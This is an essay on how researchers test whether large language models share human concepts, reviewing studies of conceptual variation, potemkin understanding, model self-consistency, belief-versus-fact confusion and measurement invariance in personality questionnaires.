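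To check that the distances were meaningful, the researchers also showed each participant pairs of descriptions and asked which better matched their own understanding of the concept. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a forest and a small orchid in a pot. Participants chose the description closer to their own definition 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But another participant's definition predicted these choices nearly as well, at 60.6 per cent. Most of the definitions' predictive power therefore came from what participants had in common, and the differences between them, which the method is meant to measure, added only 2.4 percentage points.

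In a second paper with the same main title, Durstewitz (2026) compared people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. He gave it 25 sensitive words, such as "addiction" and "gender", and asked it 20 times per word for the first three words that came to mind. The human answers came from a large existing survey of word associations. For 22 of the 25 words, the model was closer to the average person than people were to each other. The exceptions were "gender" and "addiction", where there was no clear difference, and "suicide", where the model was further away.

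A model could be closer to people, on average, than they are to each other just by always giving middling answers, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If three people stand at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, the average distance between them is 6.7, but a point at 5 is on average only 3.3 from them. Gemini's answers do seem to have been bunched together. The distances between them varied much less than the distances between people's answers, with a standard deviation of 0.012 compared with 0.042.

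The same distinction between the average and the spread helps to reconcile Murthy and colleagues' result with a more encouraging one. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models with downloadable weights which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model made 35,000 of these judgements about 128 objects, including a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers used the judgements to build a map of the objects for each model, then measured how well each map fitted one based on 4.7 million human judgements. Models trained to follow instructions fitted better than those that were not, while size mattered little. But the human map pools the answers of 12,340 people, so a model could match it perfectly and still show none of the variation among them.

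Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, first tested behaviour by giving models a description and asking for the word it described. After 24 examples, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers then went beyond behaviour and used the model's internal state after each description to predict human judgements. When people chose the odd one out of three, the predictions matched their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of 68 per cent set by how often people agreed with each other. Predictions of people's ratings, such as how fast different animals are, had a median correlation of 0.82 with the actual ratings across 52 scales. The predictions were worst when people seemed to be judging by colour or texture.

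Tests that use words may also miss differences in concept between people. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings from 236 countries and territories and found cultural differences that word comparisons miss, especially for objects people handle. Two verbal tasks can also produce different maps of how concepts are related. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), which tested an earlier generation of models, found that these maps agreed across three tasks for people but not for the models.

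### What were the participants disagreeing about?

Suppose two people can both pick out every penguin in a zoo. One, who has stood beside a breeding colony, says penguins are noisy, while the other, who has seen them only in photographs, says they are not. They share a concept of a penguin but differ in a belief about penguins, and therefore in their conception, which is all their beliefs about penguins taken together. But the clustering model uses only their answers, so if enough questions divide people into the same two groups, it will classify the groups as having different concepts of a penguin.

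Another person may know exactly how loud a penguin colony is and still say that penguins are not noisy, because she reserves the word for things like road drills. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have understood the adjectives differently. An answer to "Is a penguin noisy?" therefore depends on which birds someone counts as penguins, how loud they think those birds are, and how loud something must be to count as noisy. A single answer cannot separate these three unknowns, since it could not separate even the two in the drug example.

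Similarity questions avoid the adjectives, but they leave people to decide which similarities matter. Two people who know the same facts may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale because one is thinking about feathers and the other about swimming. Marti and colleagues reply that different judgements still point to some underlying difference. That is fair, but the difference may be in what each person was paying attention to rather than in their concepts.

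The method found more concepts for politicians than for animals. But everyone who answered questions about Donald Trump presumably had the same man in mind, so the name had the same extension for all of them. We would expect this result if the method mostly detected beliefs and attitudes, because Americans disagree far more about their politicians than about animals such as finches.

The vector-space studies have the same weakness. Everyone's concept of a plant includes both oaks and orchids, so a preference for one description is little evidence of which things someone counts as plants. A model that rated cheetahs as slow would be wrong about cheetahs, whatever its concept of a cheetah.

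*Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, did better on this point. It described borderline cases to 104 people and asked which of two opposite words applied. For example, it asked whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice. Like the second drug question, these questions supply the facts, so a difference in the answers is more likely to come from what people mean by the word.

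The clustering suggested about five concepts per word, for both political words and common nouns. The extra variety found earlier for politicians did not appear, but the comparison is loose because political words such as "justice" do not name politicians. Answers to some items could still reflect beliefs. For instance, whether someone counts home schooling as education or ignorance depends on what they think happens in it.

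Martí and colleagues give an example of how much such a difference can matter. Toxicologists use "hazard" for anything that could cause harm, even water, which can be fatal if you drink too much. Most people use the word for things that are likely to cause harm. Martí and colleagues suggest that a Californian judge took the word in its everyday sense when reading a report that called coffee a hazard, and so ruled that customers needed a warning.

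Someone who thinks that concepts consist partly of beliefs can defend the larger counts. If expecting noise is part of having the concept of a penguin, the person who visited the colony and the person who saw the photographs have different concepts, and the method correctly separated them. Marti and colleagues make this defence, noting that on several theories the meaning of "Trump" depends on the features people associate with him.

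If every belief about penguins is part of the concept, every difference in belief is also a difference in concept, and no test can distinguish the two. Few defenders of the view include every belief. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey, for example, argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that a concept's content depends partly on what it refers to in the world and partly on some of the inferences people draw with it. Other inferences reflect only what people believe about the things in question, and she says the challenge for psychologists is to tell the two kinds of inference apart. Counting clusters does not do this, because it gives every question the same weight.

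### If penguins turned out to be silent

One way to test whether a belief is part of a concept, which we can call counterfactual revision, is to ask whether the concept would still apply if the belief were false. For example, we could ask someone whether penguins would still be penguins if zoologists discovered that none had ever made a sound, and that every recording of one was really of another bird. Someone who says no is using noise to decide what counts as a penguin, while someone who says yes only believes that penguins are noisy. Similarly, people who still call a dog a dog after surgeons make it look like a raccoon are not treating its looks as essential.

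For a word like "lie", changing one feature may be enough. The tester asks the model to suppose that Sue was sincere and checks whether it still says that she lied. The test is harder to use with a concept that has many features. Someone might agree that penguins would still be penguins if they were silent, or brown, or able to fly, but not call a silent brown bird flying over a hedge a penguin. No single feature is essential to their concept, but some combination may be, so the tester has to remove features together, and ten features can be removed in 1,023 combinations.

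People may also be poor judges of what they would do. Dalton might well have said that anything divisible was not an atom, which would make indivisibility part of the concept. But when physicists split atoms they went on calling them atoms, which would make indivisibility only a belief about them.

A tester can ask a model how it would classify things after a discovery, and can also simulate the discovery. In one conversation, the tester asks whether penguins would still be penguins if they turned out to be silent. In another, the tester gives the model a convincing report that penguins are silent and asks it to sort descriptions of birds. If the model answers yes in the first conversation but stops classifying the birds as penguins in the second, its prediction is poor evidence of what its concept is.

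Either conversation could give a misleading result. A model that knows penguins are loud may not fully accept the report, just as it may not accept an invented rate for a real drug. The model may also repeat what philosophers have written about such cases, as models seemed to do with Moore's sentences. An invented animal would avoid both problems, but the result would then be about a concept the model had just learned.

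### Baby worms and short worms

*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) offers a more demanding test. A mother who doubted Carey's claim that young children have a different concept of a baby asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said that they do, and that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows. Then she asked about worms. He thought for a long time and answered, "No ...worms have short worms." He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger ones to look after them. When she pressed him, he said that you could think of short worms as baby worms, but then you might as well think of small rocks as baby rocks.

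The mother had no reason to think her son meant anything unusual by "baby dogs" until she asked about worms. But Carey grants that the story does not prove he had a different concept, because a child with unusual beliefs about worms might say the same thing. She therefore borrows a stronger criterion from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Two systems of concepts are locally incommensurable when some central claims in each cannot be translated into the other.

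Her best example is heat. If you pour together a cup of water at 80 degrees Fahrenheit and another at 100, you get water at 90 degrees, not 180, but the amounts of heat in the two cups do add up. Temperature and amount of heat are different kinds of quantity. Carey and Marianne Wiser studied the writings of the Academy of Florence, whose members investigated heat in the seventeenth century, and concluded that the members had a single concept covering both. What the members called degree of heat was sometimes temperature and sometimes the amount of heat.

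A modern translator could replace the phrase with "temperature" in some sentences and "amount of heat" in others. Every sentence would then refer to the right thing, but the text would no longer be coherent, because its argument depends on a single quantity throughout. The translator could instead keep the old phrase and explain it in a note, but Carey counts that as teaching the reader a new language.

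Concepts can also merge, as when physicists dropped Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion. Not every new distinction changes the existing concept. A two-year-old who calls collies and poodles "dogs" will later learn to tell them apart and still use "dog". But after the chemist Joseph Black separated heat from temperature in the eighteenth century, scientists had no use for a concept that covered both.

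Carey also considers a rival explanation based on belief. The Florentines might have had two concepts but wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together. They could then have used one in place of the other, and many of their sentences would have looked the same as if they had only one concept. Carey and Wiser therefore looked at what the Florentines did. The Florentines never measured the two quantities separately or tried to find out how they were related, as Black later did. That counts against the rival explanation, since someone with both concepts could have asked how they were related.

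Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, found a similar split in childhood. Younger children's concept of weight centred on how heavy something feels, and by the age of eight or nine, children had separate concepts of weight and density. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey answers critics of her later book. Some doubted that learning ever involves breaks of this kind, while others thought they were much more common than she had said.

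A tester could apply Carey's test to a model by starting with a word like "risky", which the model might use without distinguishing how likely a harm is from how bad it would be. The tester would ask about cases where likelihood and severity differ sharply, such as a near-certain bruise and a one-in-a-million chance of death, and then try to translate the answers. If "likely to cause harm" can replace "risky" everywhere, the model has a familiar concept under an unusual name. If the translation has to keep switching between "likely" and "severe", while the model draws conclusions that follow only if the two are the same thing, it may have a single concept that people lack. The tester would have to check that those conclusions are consistent with each other, because careless use of the word would also make the translation switch.

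The rival explanation is that the model believes likely harms are always severe. To test this, the tester can tell the model about a bruise that is likely but trivial. A model with only a false belief should be able to describe the exception and correct itself, while a model whose concept fuses likelihood with severity should have trouble saying what the exception is.

Carey discusses how children could end up with concepts so different from adults' when they learn their words from adults. She answers that children have to attach those words to concepts they already have. A language model also learns its words from people, and it learns from enough textbooks to explain the difference between heat and temperature well. If a tester asked it for definitions, it would probably repeat ours, so it would be better to give it problems and see whether it distinguishes heat from temperature when solving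 them.

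## What does inconsistent use of a concept show?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compared how models define words with how they use them. In their opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then tried to write lines in that scheme, but they did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the lines rhymed, it said no. The paper calls such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

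Inconsistency like this could mean that a model has no stable concept. It could also come from slips, false beliefs about particular cases, or a misreading of the question.

### What does passing an exam prove?

A haiku is a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Teachers can't test a student on every possible poem, so they ask a few questions and assume that a student who answers them correctly understands what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line needs 8 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

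The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that takes any relevant text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid example of the concept and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in Fₕ that gives all the right answers.

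Suppose that people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways, and that a model has a third misunderstanding:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem | 7-5-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person: the lines need 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person: any three lines will do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model: any three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

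A person who makes either of the two human mistakes would accept the 5-8-5 poem, so any person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. That makes this single question a keystone. The model also rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but then accepts the 7-5-5 poem. Passing the exam therefore proves that a model understands the concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The paper states this condition as Fₗ = Fₕ, where Fₗ is the set of interpretations that models might have, although it would be enough for every interpretation in Fₗ to be in Fₕ.

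*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can memorise definitions and standard problems without understanding them, and that the paper offers no way to prove that a keystone set is sufficient. The haiku example has this weakness, since some people probably think that any three lines with 17 syllables make a haiku. To detect that misunderstanding, the exam would also need the 7-5-5 poem. But adding it wouldn't make the exam a reliable test of models, because an exam designed around human mistakes can still miss mistakes that people never make.

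### Correct definitions, wrong uses

In the main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, using three tasks:

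- classification, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme);
- generation, such as inventing a game in which both players have a strategy that is always better than their others;
- editing, such as filling a gap in a poem to make it a haiku.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. The classification figure is twice the share of wrong answers, because guessing would get half of them right and the researchers wanted guessing to score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples and failed about 40 per cent of the other tasks. (The LessWrong reply halves all three figures, but the paper had doubled only the first.)

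Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a harder exam, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

### Does a model agree with itself?

A model that defines "haiku" correctly and then misclassifies poems might have a consistent concept that differs from ours, such as "any poem with 17 syllables", or it might have several conflicting ideas of a haiku. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. A model with the 17-syllable concept might write a 7-5-5 poem when asked for a haiku, but it would also classify that poem as a haiku, so its answers would be consistent.

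The incoherence score is the share of texts on which a model's verdicts conflict, again doubled. It ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which gave conflicting verdicts on about 1.5 per cent of its texts, to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which did so on about 32 per cent. The average was 0.22, or about 11 per cent of texts. Strictly, a model that gives two verdicts on the same poem has no interpretation in the paper's sense, because f gives each poem only one.

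Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come from incoherence as well as misunderstanding. That may be right for GPT-4o, but it does not fit DeepSeek-R1, which was inconsistent about only 2 per cent of its own texts but misclassified nearly a quarter of the researchers' examples. The LessWrong reply raises the same puzzle about reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were more consistent than other models but no better at using the concepts. One likely reason is that a model can write easy examples for itself, while the researchers' examples included entries from poetry competitions and posts from Reddit.

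Even frequent disagreement need not mean that a model has conflicting concepts. Suppose a model has one fixed concept but makes a slip with probability s when it writes an example, and again with probability s when it judges one. It will disagree with itself whenever exactly one of the two goes wrong, which has probability

2 × s × (1 − s).

If s is 6 per cent, the model will be inconsistent 11 per cent of the time, like the average model in the study. If s is 20 per cent, it will be inconsistent 32 per cent of the time, like GPT-4o. A tester could check for slips by having the model judge the same poem many times. Slips should appear in only some of the judgements, while a real conflict between how the model writes haikus and how it judges them should appear every time.

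GPT-4o's failed rhyme also looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of a concept. Its explanation of the scheme and its verdict on the lines were right, and only the lines were wrong. Someone who cannot draw a circle freehand can usually see that her drawing isn't one, and we would not doubt that she knows what a circle is. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that no person would give this combination of answers. Most people would indeed notice that their lines did not rhyme before handing them over. But GPT-4o did not reason in writing before it answered, so it had less opportunity to correct its lines. This may partly explain why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so much better.

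The study did not give people the same tests. It argues from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. The closest human figure comes from Marti and colleagues' work on animals and politicians, where people changed 12 per cent of their answers when asked the same question again, making them about as inconsistent as the average model. But this comparison favours the models, because people were answering questions about similarity, which often have no right answer, whereas the models were judging examples they had been asked to write.

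Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automated test that needs no experts. A model first answers an exam question. If the answer is correct, the model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and then grades its answers in a new conversation. To catch models that approve of everything, the researchers also had models write and grade slightly wrong answers. In one example, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected that answer when grading it. On average, the models' grades were wrong by this standard 31 per cent of the time. The paper doubles this rate and reports it as 0.62.

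The paper describes this as a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses any case in which a model makes a mistake and then judges it correct. But it is a lower bound on misunderstood concepts only if every disagreement comes from a misunderstood concept. A disagreement could also arise, for example, because Claude understood what a third cousin is but miscounted the generations.

### Errors about the case

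Some of the classification errors may also come from beliefs. For the psychological biases, the researchers used 40 Reddit posts and took the majority verdict of three psychologists as the correct answer. In one post, a 19-year-old man says that his girlfriend guards her phone and that he doesn't know what is going on. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish or hidden motives. A model could accept that definition and still disagree with them about what the man assumes. A model that rejects a real haiku may likewise have miscounted the syllables.

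A tester can check for this by supplying the facts. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, does so with questions that need the same knowledge but take different amounts of work to apply it. At the middle level of difficulty, stating the relevant knowledge raised accuracy to between 83 and 100 per cent for seven of the eight models. At the hardest level, accuracy with the knowledge supplied was only 63 to 94 per cent, and explaining how to apply it added another 3 to 15 percentage points. Missing knowledge therefore explained most of the errors on the easier questions but fewer on the harder ones. In the haiku case, a tester could tell the model how many syllables each line has. If the model still answered wrongly, it would either have a different rule or have trouble applying the right one.

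The potemkin framework also allows only one correct interpretation of a concept, so it counts every coherent alternative as a misunderstanding. Toxicologists and most other people would fail each other's exams on the word "hazard", because toxicologists apply it even to water. A single correct answer is reasonable in game theory, where terms have agreed definitions, but less so for a bias that psychologists may define differently. To find out whether a model has a different concept, a tester has to look for a rule that fits the model's answers, whether or not they match the answer key.

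### Tests on newer models

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and researchers have often been slow to adopt newer ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that GPT-4o was still the most common main model in academic evaluations published in early 2026.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a wider set of self-grading tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts. They adjusted the scores for guessing:

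adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

Agreement is adjusted for guessing, so that perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones, and the mean of the two is 0.78. If guessing would be right half the time, the incoherence score in the earlier study can be converted to this scale by subtracting it from 1. The older models then also score 0.78. The match is partly luck, because the concepts and most of the models were different, but there is no sign here that newer models have overcome the problem.

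The scores depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on its own valid examples, but only 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. That low score is weak evidence about how the model understands the concept in the question, because the model may have rewritten the question badly or tended to avoid that option.

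Mistral Large scored −0.44 on its own invalid examples, which means it contradicted itself more often than not. A model with no stable concept should score about 0, the same as guessing. A score well below 0 suggests something more systematic, such as interpreting the two instructions in opposite senses.

A model can be consistent and still be unreliable. If it has a fixed but wrong idea of when a symptom is urgent, its answers will still be consistent with each other. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models on a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as mistakes, and found that models with higher self-consistency repeated more of them.

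*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) avoided disputes over word meanings by testing rules about coloured grids. It used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver uses a few pairs of grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, tried 400 puzzles. For each one, they also had to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the original puzzles, but they passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent.

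A program is a definition that a computer can apply, so the researchers could check each model's other answers against the rule it had written. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer matched the program only 21.1 per cent of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The models did contradict them, but the low percentage adds little evidence, because a wrong answer can never match a program that captures the official rule completely.

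In the 21.1 per cent of mistakes that did match, the model seems to have found a different rule that also fitted the puzzle, and to have followed it in both tasks. This was possible because the researchers counted a program as correct if it worked on all the grids in the original puzzle, so it could still differ from the official rule on other grids. This is a small example of a coherent rival concept, and a test that scored only right and wrong answers would have counted it as a failure to understand.

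The puzzles allow many such rivals. In one, each row of a three-by-three grid contains a grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. An earlier set of programs extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into thirds. Other extensions would also fit the examples, and a solver has little reason to choose this one. Only about 3 per cent of the models' programs were correct on grids from the broader set.

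Many of the other failures look like slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five extra tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and on 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. The researchers then retested it on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 per cent when given a single task five times. Varying the tasks exposed more failures, but repeating one task would have revealed most of the unreliability. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models on low reasoning settings, which probably made slips more common.

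### When a model answers a different question

A model can also fail a test of a concept because it has misread the task. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms and asked models to find the faulty ones. Every model missed the fault in 69 definitions, 62 of which had structural changes, such as a missing phrase. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning restored the missing phrase, describing a standby component as taking over when the main one fails, and the model then marked the incomplete definition as correct. It seems to have had the right concept, but it interpreted the definition charitably, much as Davidson's interpreter would, when the task called for a literal reading.

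Researchers have studied misreading most closely with the concept of belief itself. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, even though the claim is false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested GPT-4o on this example, and the model called the answer undeterminable.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a larger version of that study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, putting 13,000 questions to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and older models were 38.6 per cent less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the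 drop was 1.6 per cent for the newer models and 15.5 per cent for the older ones.

The newer models reported Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, which they could not have done if their concept of belief allowed people to believe only what is true. So a faulty concept of this kind does not explain why they denied beliefs that users stated. James Zou, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user. The models may also have taken the question to be about whether the belief was true, since people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it.

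Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this with 18 expressions, including "believe", "suppose", "was told" and "seriously doubt". They gave ten models with downloadable weights 500 true and 500 false statements from the earlier study. They followed "I suppose that…", for example, with the question "Do I suppose that…?", so the correct answer was always yes. With "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false.

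The reversal for "seriously doubt" is what we would expect if the models were judging whether the user was right. A model that is checking facts will answer no when the user believes a false statement, because the user is wrong, and yes when the user doubts it, because the user is right.

The models' written reasoning often shows them doing this. Gemma 3 12B began one answer with "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then pointed out that the user had named the wrong pope and the wrong religion in a statement about the First Crusade, and answered no. Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 samples of reasoning and found that the models mainly checked the facts in 43 per cent of them. On false statements, the models were right 25 per cent of the time when they mainly checked the facts and 76 per cent of the time otherwise.

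Some questions might both prompt fact-checking and be harder to answer, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. One version reminded the model to answer a question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without this reminder.

| Expression | True statements | True, with reminder | False statements | False, with reminder |
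|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 86.2 | 94.5 | 48.3 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 83.2 | 89.1 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 79.0 | 90.0 | 57.0 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 54.4 | 78.1 | 69.1 | 80.6 |

An instruction to check the facts had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on false statements from 48.3 to 37.2 per cent for the four verbs in the top row. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can report beliefs but confuse the task with fact-checking. They found some support for this in Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on false statements rose from 59 to 71 per cent when they reduced the weight it gave to the words of the claim while answering. Most of the other models hardly changed.

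One weakness of the experiment is that the correct answer was always yes, so an instruction that merely made models say yes more often would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes". A better test would include questions whose correct answer is no, such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?" Still, a general preference for "yes" would not explain the models' written reasoning or the reversal with "seriously doubt", both of which suggest fact-checking.

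The models also varied widely around these averages. Without the reminder, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right answer for 93 per cent of the false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a much newer model, did so for 33 per cent. The reminder raised Qwen's score to 96 per cent. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

### Changing the wording and the task

If Nguyen and Salim had used only "believe", they could have reported that the models had a poor grasp of belief. If they had used only "seriously doubt", they might have reported that the models recognised doubts about falsehoods better than doubts about truths. A tester should therefore vary the wording and the task before concluding that a model has a different concept. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues list useful things to vary in questions about belief, including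 how certain the speaker sounds, what evidence she mentions and whether she states her belief or takes it for granted.

Varying the task can also reveal problems with the test. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark, uses several question formats to test whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation that people join and leave. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong post, reports a rerun with newer models. On a strict measure that requires every answer about a scenario to be right, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. The models did much better at choosing between two stated options than at listing everyone who knew something, while people did about equally well in every format.

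But one of the models' supposed errors was a reasonable answer. In that scenario, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. The benchmark's answer is that Collin believes Nina does not know about the tradition, because she was not there when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena.

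The same checks would help with Sue, who said something false that she believed. Suppose a model says she lied. The table shows what a tester should expect from four kinds of model.

| The model | Same question again | Reworded question | Original question, after stating that Sue was sincere | Judging its own examples of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calls every falsehood a lie | Lied | Lied | Lied | Agrees with itself |
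| thinks Sue was insincere | Lied | Lied | Did not lie | Agrees with itself |
| took the question to be whether Sue's statement was false | Lied | Did not lie | Lied | Agrees with itself |
| has no stable concept of a lie | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often disagrees |

A model that makes occasional slips will also vary in its answers, but most of its answers to a given question will be the same, so the tester should ask each question several times. The new wording also has to remove the misunderstanding. "Did Sue lie, or was she honestly mistaken?" probably would, but "Did Sue tell a lie?" might not, because the model could misread it in the same way as the original question.

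Using a word differently in different settings can be sensible. A toxicologist may call water a hazard at work but use the everyday sense of "hazard" at home, so her usage follows a separate rule in each place. A model might count a polite fib as a lie in a court transcript but not in a conversation about a birthday present. To distinguish this from incoherence, the tester should ask about many cases in each setting. If the model's answers are steady within each setting and change only between them, it has two concepts for one word, and the tester can compare each with ours.

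## Do test scores mean the same thing across people and AI systems?

Suppose a person and a model each rate the statement "I am talkative" several times, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The person averages 3.0 and the model 3.5. The model may be more talkative than the person, or it may give higher ratings for the same amount of talk.

Psychologists face this problem whenever they give one questionnaire to two groups of people. They want the test to have measurement invariance, which means that every item relates to the measured trait in the same way in each group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's score on a human test that hasn't been checked for this to the number a heart-rate monitor might display on a robot arm, which has no pulse.

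### Two ways to score 3.5

Sühr and colleagues write the answer X to an item as

X = α + λξ + ε.

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, a latent variable. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the part of the answer that does not depend on the trait, and ε is random noise.

Let λ be 0.8 and the person's trait level be 3. With an intercept of 0.6, the person's answers average 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. A model with the same trait level and an intercept of 1.1 averages 3.5. A model with the person's intercept and a trait level of 3.625 also averages 3.5, since 0.6 + 0.8 × 3.625 = 3.5. The half-point gap can therefore come from a difference in the trait or in how the model interprets the item.

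The drug example raised the same problem. If ξ were a degree of belief, a gap in ξ would be a difference in belief, but a gap in α could be a difference in concept. A system with a lower cut-off for "likely" will agree more readily that rain is likely than another system that assigns rain the same probability.

The formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from William Meredith (1993), is

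F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every trait level y and group g, where F is the distribution of answers. Two respondents with the same trait level must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. An extra unit of the trait then adds the same amount to everyone's answer, so a tester can compare the gap between two models with the gap between two people. The tester still can't compare a model's level with a person's, because their intercepts may differ.

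Adding a reverse-keyed item can help. People with more of the trait agree with such an item less. For example, "I am quiet" might have a loading of −0.8 and an intercept of 5.4.

| | "I am talkative" | "I am quiet" |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a trait level of 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model with a trait level of 3.625 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Model with a trait level of 3 that rates everything 0.5 higher | 3.5 | 3.5 |

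The second item distinguishes a talkative model from one that gives high ratings to everything, but it does not rule out a difference in concept. A model with the same trait level as the person might apply "talkative" more widely than people do and "quiet" more narrowly. This could raise its first answer by 0.5 and lower its second by 0.5, so that both answers exactly match those of the more talkative model.

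### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Many language models fail even the simpler check. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that models handled reverse-keyed items differently from people, and some gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite. An average score can hide this. If a model answers 4 to everything and half the items are reverse-keyed, scoring turns the 4s on those items into 2s, and the model averages 3. Human averages on one such test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look ordinary.

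Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. For each respondent, they averaged the answers to forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and, separately, to reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Across respondents, the two averages will correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement.

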